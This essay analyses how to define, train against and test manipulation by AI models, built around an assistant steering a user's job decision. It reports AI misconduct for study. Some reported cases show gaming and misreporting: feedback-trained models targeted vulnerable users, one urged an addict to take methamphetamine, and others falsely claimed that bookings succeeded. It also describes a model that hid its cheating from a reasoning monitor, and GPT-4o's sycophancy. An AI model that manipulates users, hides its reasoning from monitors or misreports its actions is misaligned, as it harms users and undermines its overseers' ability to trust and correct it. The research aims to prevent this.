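Suppose a hundred people in Mara's position read everything and think for a month, and sixty of them endorse accepting. The table shows how far each of the assistant's options is from that figure.

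| What the assistant does | Forecast that Mara accepts | Distance from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 50% | 10 points |
| Gives a plain table | 55% | 5 points |
| Opens with the salary | 80% | 20 points |
| Opens with her father | 30% | 30 points |

The plain table moves people closer to what they would endorse, and the two strong openings move them further away. This result depends on the answers' effects, not on the assistant's forecasts, so better forecasts don't change it. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a language model has intentions.

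But because the definition ignores intentions, it also misses some manipulation. If ninety of the hundred would endorse accepting, the salary opening counts as non-manipulative even if Mara's new employer paid for it, because 80% is closer to 90% than 50% is. So does a guilt trip that leads people to a decision they would endorse. Tarsney is mainly concerned with protecting people from harmful effects, and the definition may be good enough for that purpose. It explains less well what Mara could complain about if she learned of the payment.

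Testing a model this way would require comparing what people choose without it, what they choose after reading its answers, and what they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work per model. He therefore proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context. These systems would also have to predict what people would endorse, but researchers could check a sample of the predictions.

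Giving Mara a month and every relevant document still leaves open the order in which she reads them. Suppose she considers all six facts about the job, but gives only half weight to any fact that goes against the way she is already leaning. If she starts with the salary and then alternates between facts against and facts in favour, her total is

3 − 1.5 + 2 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = +3.

If she starts with her father and alternates the other way, it is

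−3 + 1.5 − 2 + 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −3.

She has considered everything in both cases, and semi-ideal conditions don't rule out her bias. An assistant that chose the order of her reading could therefore determine what she endorsed, and then truthfully say it was helping her towards a choice she would endorse. Researchers could guard against this by giving many people like her the facts in random order. In this example, they would accept as often as they declined, which would show that the baseline favours neither answer.

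### After ideal reflection

A more ambitious baseline is what Mara would conclude with unlimited time and no biases. An assistant would be advising her if it moved her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moved her away. In the essay where he doubts that manipulation has a precise definition, Byrnes thinks this baseline deserves consideration. But he asks whether someone with infinite time to reflect would go mad, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to have such an abstract aim.

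Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the theory behind this baseline, which holds that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He names three problems, and Mara's decision illustrates each. The first is circularity, because someone has to choose how to idealize Mara, and that choice already depends on what they think matters. The second is indeterminacy, because an ideal Mara who reflected at her father's house might disagree with one who reflected in the new city. The third is passivity, because if an ideal Mara's verdict settles the question, the real Mara only has to find out what it is instead of deciding for herself.

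Predicting people well doesn't solve any of these problems. As *Whose expected value?* points out, we have to specify an ideal agent through some process of reflection, and more accurate predictions don't determine which process we should choose.

Nobody can check the assistant's forecast that Mara's ideal self would accept, either, because her ideal self will never make the choice. Researchers can score forecasts of what people will actually do, but two assistants with equally good scores could give opposite answers about her ideal self, and Mara couldn't tell which was right. An assistant that wanted her to go could always say that her ideal self agreed.

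### Why approval afterwards rewards changing the judge

Asking the real Mara seems simpler. She can approve of the influence before it has had its effect (foresight approval) or afterward (hindsight approval). Hindsight approval seems better at first, since by then she knows how things turned out.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, give an example of what can go wrong. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advert for you to watch. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote yourself to making them. You look back over your reasoning and find nothing wrong with it, and by your new standards the advert did you a great favour.

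The same thing can happen without a scheming marketer if developers train an assistant on the approval users give afterwards. A user's rating depends on what happened and on her standards when she gives it, so the assistant can raise it by improving what happens or by changing her standards. Training reinforces whatever earned high ratings, so if her standards are easier to change than her situation, the assistant will learn to change her standards.

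Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put numbers on this. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he gives the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, the total after n conspiracy theories is

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2).

This is positive from the third one onwards and reaches 800 by the tenth, because the original Bob's objection counts only once while the new Bob's approval keeps adding up.

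Another of their examples is closer to what an assistant does. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome.

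Mara might approve of either decision once she has settled into it. Suppose that a year later, 95% of people who took a job like hers are glad they did, and 90% of those who stayed are glad they stayed. After the salary opening, the share who approve of their decision is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% = 94%.

After the opening about her father, it is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 90% = 91.5%.

An assistant that tried to maximize this approval would open with the salary. Approval might be higher after that opening only because people who have gone to the trouble of moving are more eager to believe it was worthwhile. An auditor who surveyed users would find that over 90% were happy with their decisions after either opening, and would probably conclude that nothing was wrong. Better forecasting makes the problem worse, because the assistant can predict both choices and approval, and can look for influences that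 people will later be glad of.

### Approval in advance, and how hindsight returns

Before you watched the paperclip advert, you had no reason to prefer it to any other. Almost all the versions of you who might have watched different adverts would think a life devoted to paperclips was a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the actual outcome with the average over possible worlds that look equally good to you beforehand. You don't have to understand how the advert works, or even know that anyone has manipulated you. The idea relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless someone has selected an action very carefully.

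If Mara has no preference in advance among the assistant's three written answers, the average chance that she accepts is

(80% + 30% + 55%) / 3 = 55%.

The plain table matches the average exactly, and each strong opening is 25 points away from it. But the average depends on which answers we include. If the assistant had also drafted ten variants of the salary opening with the same effect, the average would be 74%, and the plain table would look like the exception.

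The unusual outcome may also be the good one. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad. Averaging over atmospheres would then make madness look like the correct result and sanity look like the result of interference. They would presume that the average is right but let arguments override that presumption, such as the argument that ordinary air is closest to what people have always breathed. They call the whole approach their best guess and say it needs much more work.

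People can also ask for approval in advance and get hindsight approval without noticing. To judge a plan in advance, someone has to look at a prediction of where it leads. If the predicted future is strange or complicated, it is easiest to ask whether the people in it will be happy, and the future with the contented paperclip makers is then approved again. Mara would make the same mistake if she asked, "Will I be glad I moved?" and accepted the assistant's help because it truthfully answered, "Almost certainly." She would be giving her approval today, but by the standards of a later Mara whom the move had changed. It would be better to ask how often she would see her father and judge the answer by what she cares about now.

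Christiano and colleagues try to prevent this by separating the person who judges a future from the people living in it. For example, the Mara who would have read the plain table could judge how life turned out for the Mara who read the salary opening. Changing the second Mara's standards would then gain the assistant nothing. For the distant future, they suggest a chain in which you choose a near-future version of yourself whom you trust, that version chooses the next, and so on. Small errors could add up, though Christiano and colleagues point out that people already run this risk in ordinary life. These judges also exist only in the AI's predictions, and current simulations don't distinguish well between individuals, which is a more immediate problem for Mara.

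Relying on earlier preferences also has a drawback, because people sometimes ought to change. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who has unhealthy patterns of thought and approves of them. A therapy chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. He would approve of an assistant that encouraged his ambition and regret it later, which is the reverse of the paperclip advert example.

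They compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count as people change. Every one either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. They also found that the same numbers could describe influence that seems good. If Bob had disliked classical music and learned to love it, his ratings could be the same as in the conspiracy example, and most people would call that change education. Therefore, even perfect knowledge of what a user approves of before and after a change isn't always enough to distinguish education from manipulation.

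### Permission for kinds of influence

A more limited use of foresight approval avoids many of these problems. Before Mara has a particular decision to make, the assistant could ask her which kinds of influence she wants from it. She might say that it should correct her when she has a fact wrong, push her hard in a medical emergency, never use guilt, and take a side only if she asks. When the job offer arrives, the assistant can tell her that the office is closing but can't argue for either city unless she asks.

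Mara can decide whether she wants anyone to use guilt on her without predicting where she will live or who she will become. An example from Harms shows why permission should cover the method and not just the result. On Monday he would like to be someone who wants to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that gave him what he wanted might rearrange it anyway, while one that needed his permission for the method would not.

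An assistant that knows Mara well could also word its request for permission to get a yes. "May I help you see what you would be missing?" will probably get a yes more often than "May I try to change your mind?" The developer should therefore write the questions, use the same ones for everyone, and ask them when the user first signs up. The assistant then has no record of her to learn from and has not yet influenced her. After five years of daily conversations, her approval may partly reflect what the assistant has taught her to like.

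People also need to be able to change their minds, or the permissions will hold them to preferences they have outgrown. But when Alice asks for fast food, it can be hard to tell whether she has reconsidered her diet or is just hungry. One compromise is to delay new permissions by a few days but let users withdraw old ones immediately. The assistant should not be allowed to suggest new permissions, since it could predict when users are most likely to agree and ask then.

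Even a careful list leaves the assistant with choices. If Mara allows it to use vivid examples, it might have fifty honest ones and pick the one most likely to get her to leave. Her permission doesn't cover selecting examples to produce a particular decision, so the assistant still has to follow the rule against selecting them based on the choice it predicts she will make, unless she has asked it to take a side.

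She might also permit something plainly manipulative. If she asks the assistant to make her feel guilty every Sunday until she rings her father, it will use guilt because guilt works. Most people would call that manipulation, but they would probably also say it was fine because she asked for it.

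## What each account would need in training

Permissions and rules make no difference unless training gets the assistant to follow them. In the kind of training that matters most here, the model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to write more replies like those that score well. So a developer can train a model on an account of manipulation only if a person or a program can use it to score replies. The model then learns whatever earns a high score, which may not be the rule the developer intended.

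| Account | What someone would label | Who could label it | What the model could learn instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | Fear appeals, guilt and flattery, and facts with more prominence than they deserve | Trained raters for the tactics; for prominence, someone who knows how much each fact should count with this user | To steer people by means that are not on the raters' list |
| Hidden influence | Whether users could notice what moved them | Users, in interviews afterwards, though they are often wrong about this | To add disclosures that people skip or that steer them further |
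| Information asymmetry | Whether the assistant used what it knew against the user's interests | Someone with the assistant's data and a view of the user's interests | To keep using what it knows but stop mentioning it |
| Selection on the predicted choice | Whether a different forecast would have led to a different answer | A program that compares pairs of replies | To behave well when a comparison looks artificial |
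| Endorsement | Whether the answer stays within what the user has approved, or would approve with more information | The user in advance, or a panel of informed people | To change what the judges approve of |

### What a labeller can see

Raters can label tactics fairly well. If the assistant tells Mara that her father will die alone, anyone who reads the reply can see that it appeals to fear. But if the assistant chose a true and polite answer for its effect on her, raters can't see that from the reply.

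Suppose that half the people who ask about a job offer are swayed by money, and the other half by the attractions of a new city. People in each group accept 80% of the time if the answer opens with what sways them, and 50% of the time if it opens with the other subject. One assistant works out which group each user belongs to and opens accordingly, so 80% of its users accept. Another tosses a coin, and the share of its users who accept is

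0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%.

Both assistants open with the salary half the time and with the city half the time. A labeller could read ten thousand answers from each and find the same sentences in the same proportions. The assistants differ in who gets which answer, and a single transcript can't show that. If labellers marked down every answer that opened with the salary, they would penalise both assistants equally, and the one that steers people could steer them with its last sentence instead.

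Matching an answer to the user may also be innocent, since people who respond to money may simply care more about it. To tell whether it is, a developer would have to label pairs of replies. A program could send the same question twice, altering the user's history so that the forecasts swap, and lower the score if the assistant's opening changes with the choice it predicts. This doubles the replies the model has to write. It also requires histories that change the forecast without changing what the user needs to know, a difficulty Ward and colleagues had with GPT-4.

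Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a labeller could look there for a sentence such as "the salary will get her to say yes". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks for visible reasoning that reflects what drives the answer. But scoring the reasoning during training can make it less reliable as evidence. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model learned to stop mentioning cheating but often still cheated. A developer is probably better off using the reasoning to check a model than to train it.

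The developer could also ask the model why it chose its opening and reward truthful answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach. In their example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and developers train it by checking its answers about those measurements. Someone then asks it whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The AI may have learned to give its own best guess or to give whatever answer the developers would mark as true, and either habit would be marked correct on every question the developers can check.

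According to the theorem, no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show that such training usually fails. But no labeller has measured the assistant's forecast for an answer Mara never saw, so a model trained to explain its choice of words may learn to give explanations that labellers find believable. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

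### What developers have written

Developers also write general rules and train their models to follow them. Anthropic says that its constitution plays a crucial role in training and is the final authority on what it wants Claude to be. The January 2026 text defines manipulation as trying to influence people's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", which is a bypassing account. "Illegitimate" adds little unless we know which means are legitimate, so the constitution lists some. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

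Taken alone, the list permits opening with the salary, because a true salary is evidence. Two neighbouring rules in the constitution come closer to Mara's case: Claude must never try to create a false impression, even with true statements or "selective emphasis", and it must not pursue hidden agendas. Both rules depend on what Claude is trying to do, so better forecasts don't change what they forbid. But the rule on false impressions doesn't cover Mara if she already knows that her reasons balance, because the assistant can tip her decision without giving her a false belief. Another rule, that Claude should offer balanced perspectives and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, covers her better, but it doesn't specify what balance requires when she will read only three facts.

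The constitution also borrows from the endorsement test when it defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. It doesn't repeat the consent clause for manipulation.

According to another passage, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This warning sign belongs to the hidden-influence account, but it depends on the influencer's willingness to be open, not on what the user notices. That helps it still apply when the assistant predicts the user better than the user does. An assistant that opens with the salary to earn a fee would have something awkward to disclose, whether its forecast was vague or exact. It should disclose its reason for the opening rather than the forecast, because some users would make any forecast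 false by hearing it.

The test is less effective for an assistant with good intentions, which might be comfortable telling Mara, "I put the salary first because I think you'll be happier there." Training can also change what an assistant is comfortable saying. If raters reward a model for sounding open about its influence, it may become comfortable disclosing almost anything, including influence that most users would object to.

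In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) set a red line against allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, but did not define manipulation there. The rule concerns what people do with a model, and a rater could not apply it to the answer Mara gets. OpenAI also said in 2025 that, under the Spec, models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda, which is close to the account based on selection.

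OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

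The new Spec also has a rule about forecasts, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI tells the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information, consequences they have overlooked, or a chance to think more carefully. Someone about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection, so the model can raise that possibility. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user may eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

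This is an endorsement account that lets the model estimate what an informed Mara would want but leaves the decision to the real Mara. That limit applies however accurate the forecast is, so the account still works when the assistant predicts Mara better than she does, a case where many definitions fail. An assistant that is 95% sure she would accept the job can't accept it on her behalf, but it can still open with the salary and then wait for her decision. The instruction to raise considerations also lets the model choose which ones.

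OpenAI's separate statement, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, does help with the well-meaning assistant. It explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, and that the company doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model that followed this would not try to move Mara to another city for the general good. Mowshowitz complains, however, that several rules already settle many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. A model can learn from the angry email that it should mention regret, but it would need examples like Mara's to learn what to do when every available answer is true and polite.

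### What happens when users do the scoring

Labels are easiest to collect from users, who can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after a reply. These ratings are a form of hindsight approval, but users have very little hindsight when they give them, because the assistant is still influencing them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. One told a recovering addict that he needed a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the week. Models also learned to tell users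 that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics. The models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Some invented numbers help to explain why. Suppose that a manipulative reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 1. If the model manipulates everybody, its average rating changes by

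0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.9,

so training discourages it. If it manipulates only the vulnerable users, the average rises by 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the ratings pushes against it. A person who audited 100 conversations at random would also have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user at all (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training, and by having another language model remove bad replies from the training data. Both methods helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the models sometimes used subtler manipulation. This would be expected if the filtering model recognises certain tactics but the ratings still reward the result. The models were small and are now old. The researchers also invented the vulnerable users, so the experiments show what training does when such users exist,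 but not how common they are.

A few months later, similar feedback contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

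OpenAI's checks before the release also relied partly on approval. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead, which it later said was the wrong decision. The episode doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned to target individuals, as the models in the experiment had. But an update that flatters everyone is easier to notice than one that targets individuals, and OpenAI still released it.

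In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the link between flattery and approval in two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to reconcile.

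### Removing the reward for changing the user

Better labels are one way to deal with this. Another is to let the assistant influence Mara but give it nothing to gain from her choice. A causal diagram, in which each arrow means "affects", shows what that involves.

```
message ──> user's state ──> choice ──> reward
   │                                      ^
   └──────── quality of the answer ───────┘
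```

A developer wants to reward the lower path, because a clear and accurate message earns more reward there. On the upper path, the message changes what Mara is thinking about, which changes her choice, which changes the reward. Carroll and colleagues explain that a system has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its actions to its reward. The upper path therefore gives the assistant an incentive to control Mara's state and her choice.

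Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding only the effects that occur through the permitted paths. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to influence and hard to specify correctly. A person's political beliefs are one example. Their method leaves the values of such things unspecified and removes the agent's reason to control them, whereas most work on safe training tries to specify the right values.

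Suppose the reward in Mara's case is a grader's score for the answer's clarity, plus one point for each percentage point in her chance of accepting. Under the path-specific version, the developer calculates the second part as if the assistant had said nothing, so that part stays at 50 whatever the assistant writes.

| Answer | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the salary | 60 + 80 = 140 | 60 + 50 = 110 |
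| Opens with her father | 60 + 30 = 90 | 60 + 50 = 110 |
| Plain table | 75 + 55 = 130 | 75 + 50 = 125 |
| Says nothing | 40 + 50 = 90 | 40 + 50 = 90 |

Ordinary training favours the salary opening, whereas path-specific training favours the plain table, however accurately the assistant could predict Mara. Path-specific training also doesn't require anyone to label replies as manipulative. It applies the selection-based account to the reward instead of to the transcript.

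To use this method, a developer has to decide which parts of Mara's mind are delicate. If all of them are, the assistant gets no reward for what she learns, and has no reason to try a second explanation when the first one confuses her. If only her preferences are delicate, the developer has to separate them from her knowledge. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI system may not represent beliefs and preferences separately. An AI coach that helps people stop smoking would also get no reward for changing what they want, even though that is why they use it.

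Removing the assistant's incentive to influence its user also doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt argue that an agent with no systematic incentive to influence a delicate state is safe only if the state is stable enough that undirected side effects do little damage. Mara's choice isn't that stable, since the order of two paragraphs can shift its probability by fifty percentage points. A new reward also doesn't erase what the model learned earlier by imitating internet text, which includes plenty of sales talk.

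Nobody appears to have trained a current assistant with a path-specific objective that covers its users' beliefs and preferences. Developers do use a rough version of one when they pay raters to score replies to other people's questions. Because the score comes from the rater, the model can't raise it by changing the user's mind, but it can still raise it by impressing the rater.

A related method keeps the incentive but penalises the system for acting on it. In earlier work on recommender systems, which choose posts or videos for people, Carroll and other co-authors estimated how simulated users' preferences would have drifted without the system, and penalised it for shifting preferences away from that path. This baseline is fairer than users' initial preferences, because people change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a news service that keeps its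 readers informed. The penalty still discourages welcome changes that would not have happened without the system.

Shortening the period over which the assistant earns its reward also helps. No recommender can make someone addicted with a single video, as Carroll and colleagues note, but it may do so over a year. Farquhar and a different group of colleagues tried a version of this on language models in *MONA* (2025). An overseer scored each step by how good it looked in advance, and the model earned nothing extra for what the step later led to. In small tasks, such as writing tests and then code to pass them, this prevented the models from learning plans that cheated over several steps. The tasks didn't include users whose minds could change. However, the model can't discover good plans that its overseer doesn't recognise, such as a tutor's odd-looking first lesson that helps the student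 a month later.

### Limiting what the assistant knows about its user

A developer could instead make the forecasts worse. The assistant might forget each conversation when it ends, or use only the details a user has given for the current question. In the example of the two groups, an assistant that can't tell them apart can get at most 65% of its users to accept, whatever rule it uses to choose between the two openings. It loses the 15 percentage points it gained from knowing which group each user was in.

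This is the easiest method to try, since ChatGPT already lets people turn its memory off. It may matter, because OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that it had seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. But the predictors in *The Hidden Puppet Master* gained almost nothing from a profile once they had the transcript. If Mara writes three paragraphs about money, an assistant with no memory can still guess what will move her.

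The assistant would be less helpful. Users would have to explain their allergies every time they asked for a recipe, and the user who understands risks better through football would go back to explanations that don't work for her. OpenAI is moving in the other direction. Its new Spec has several pages on using context and a user's history, and according to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should work such information in silently or naturally where it can. This makes conversation smoother, but users are less likely to notice that an answer was tailored to them.

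An assistant that can't forecast Mara's choice can't deliberately steer it, but it also can't take care to pick the answer that would sway her least or warn her that the order matters.

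## What current evaluations of manipulation measure

Training may remove the tactics that raters recognise but leave the model with other ways of steering people, so a developer also has to test the finished model. Most tests check a model's writing for manipulative tactics or measure whether people change their minds after talking to it. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues did both.

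### The Google DeepMind study

The study consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). The 10,101 participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one that didn't.

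About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model with secret instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, it also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, it instead had instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could agree to sign a petition or consult an adviser, and they could give up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign, invest in their chosen funds or try a supplement.

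Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behavior change. To measure propensity, they had a second language model check the replies from the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, smearing another group, casting doubt on outside sources, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for tactics, and in 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal.

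The main efficacy results concern people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model. The table shows how many of them changed sides.

| Subject | Read cards | Model with a covert goal only | Model told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the model changed more minds than the cards, but telling it to use tactics made no significant difference. On policy questions, that instruction made tactics more than three times as common, while the share of people who changed sides rose by only three percentage points. In health, the model beat the cards only when told to use tactics. Participants found it repetitive on that subject, and the cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

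The effects on what people did were smaller. In the policy experiments, 34% of people who read the cards agreed to sign a petition for the side the cards favoured, compared with 39% of those who talked to the model given only a covert goal and 40% of those who talked to the model told to use tactics. In the finance experiments, 52% of people who read the cards staked some of their bonus, compared with 60% and 62%. The model had no significant effect on donations, on requests for financial advice, or on either kind of act in the health experiments. Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from one country don't reliably predict results in another.

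People were less likely to come round to the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it smeared a group or cast doubt on outside sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

### What a count of tactics leaves out

Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as harmful whether or not it works, so the weak link between propensity and efficacy doesn't refute the definition they use. But it does undermine the hope that developers could count tactics before releasing a model instead of running expensive experiments on people, because tactics don't reliably predict changed minds. A developer who cut the rate of tactics from 30% to 9% would have a model that looked much safer but changed nearly as many minds.

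The count also doesn't show how the model with only a covert goal succeeded. It may have given people good reasons, which would be rational persuasion. Or it may have picked only the true points that favoured its side, as an assistant does when it shows Mara only the three facts that will get her to accept. None of the eight tactics covers this kind of selection. An answer that opened with the salary would score zero on all of them, whatever the assistant's reason for doing so.

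The control group can't show what a one-sided selection of points does by itself, because the researchers had chosen the cards to favour one side too. Comparing the model with the cards shows only what a conversation adds to such a selection. Participants often didn't notice the slant. They gave the model an average of 3.7 out of 5 for presenting a balanced and objective view of a policy when it had only a covert goal, and 3.5 when it had instructions to use tactics.

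Even the listed tactics are hard to count. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a harder set it matched the verdict of human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed some of the hard cases hardly agreed with those raters.

### Three other designs

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured whether people ended up with a bad choice. The 233 participants considered imaginary purchases or emotional problems, each with one option that the researchers judged best and three that they judged harmful. Participants discussed these scenarios with a neutral assistant that tried to help, an assistant with a hidden aim, or an assistant with a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics.

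In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 28% of cases with the neutral assistant, 61% with the hidden aim alone, and 60% with both the hidden aim and the tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral assistant.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 13% for the neutral assistant and about 42% for each of the other two. Adding tactics to a hidden aim made little difference in either set of scenarios.

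This measure relies on an endorsement account in which the researchers decide what an informed person would choose. It can detect steering by true statements if they lead people to a worse option. It would not flag Mara's case, because she might do well in either city.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in place of human participants. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, including decisions about work and life plans. The model under test talks for four turns with GPT-4o, which plays the user. GPT-4o also judges the conversation, scoring it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as flattery, fabrication and emotional blackmail. The benchmark defines manipulation as covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation, a definition that combines the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts.

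The judge receives the tested model's private reasoning as well as its replies, so it might detect an assistant whose reasoning stated a plan to open with the salary. Otherwise, it would have to detect the steering from the reply alone. The closest strategies on its list are obfuscation and reshaping how a user sees the situation, but a clear paragraph about pay followed by a clear paragraph about her father hardly fits either. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deception by language models, has a better category, "pragmatic distortion", for true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis. But a judge could apply it only if it could identify the missing facts.

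Yue and colleagues report that the simulated users resisted less when manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89. GPT-4o played every user and judged every conversation, so the correlation may partly reflect how that one model judges manipulation and simulates people's responses to it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures the broader category of influence. In a talk on its research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) counted a system as influencing people if it gets them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not. She argued that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies but can't show how well those arguments work, because that depends on the listener. The institute therefore prefers randomised trials. By the time of the talk, it had studied nearly 100,000 people in three lines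 of research.

In the first study, about 16,000 people played games in which they had a reason to keep information from any AI partner, and the AI systems were better than humans at getting it out of them. The second tested persuasion on 77,000 people and found that the leading models produced increases of 12 to 16 percentage points. In the third, 3,500 people talked for a month to models that varied in how much they behaved like companions. The participants came to want the AI's company more but enjoyed it less.

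The persuasion trials aren't based on any of the accounts. They measure how far opinions shift, so they would register the salary opening and the news that Mara's new office is about to close in the same way. This matters because facts can inform people or steer them, depending on who chose them and why. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the published version of the persuasion study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that a model's use of facts persuaded people more than its size or any personalisation did. The companionship trial is closer to an endorsement account because it compares what people seek with what they enjoy, but an assistant that steers Mara once and leaves her content would pass it.

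### Changing the stake and nothing else

An innocent answer and a manipulative one can use the same words, so a test based on the assistant's reasons has to compare many answers. An evaluator can keep Mara, her question and the facts about the job the same, and change only what the assistant's developer stands to gain. The background instructions might mention that the new employer pays the developer a fee if Mara accepts, that her present employer pays the same fee if she stays, or that nobody pays anything. They shouldn't include a request to favour either side, because the test would then measure whether the assistant obeys that request.

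Suppose the evaluator collects 200 answers under each set of instructions and records how each answer begins. These numbers are invented.

| Who pays the developer | Opens with the salary | Opens with her father | Gives a plain table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| The new employer, if she accepts | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Her present employer, if she stays | 30% | 45% | 25% |

All 600 answers could be true, polite and free of the eight tactics. But the assistant opens with salary 25 percentage points more often when the new employer pays than when her present employer does. With 200 answers in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about five points, so who pays almost certainly affects how the assistant opens.

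If the original forecasts for the three answers are right (80%, 30% and 55%), the share of people like Mara who accept when the new employer pays is

0.55 × 80% + 0.20 × 30% + 0.25 × 55% = 63.75%,

and when her present employer pays it is

0.30 × 80% + 0.45 × 30% + 0.25 × 55% = 51.25%.

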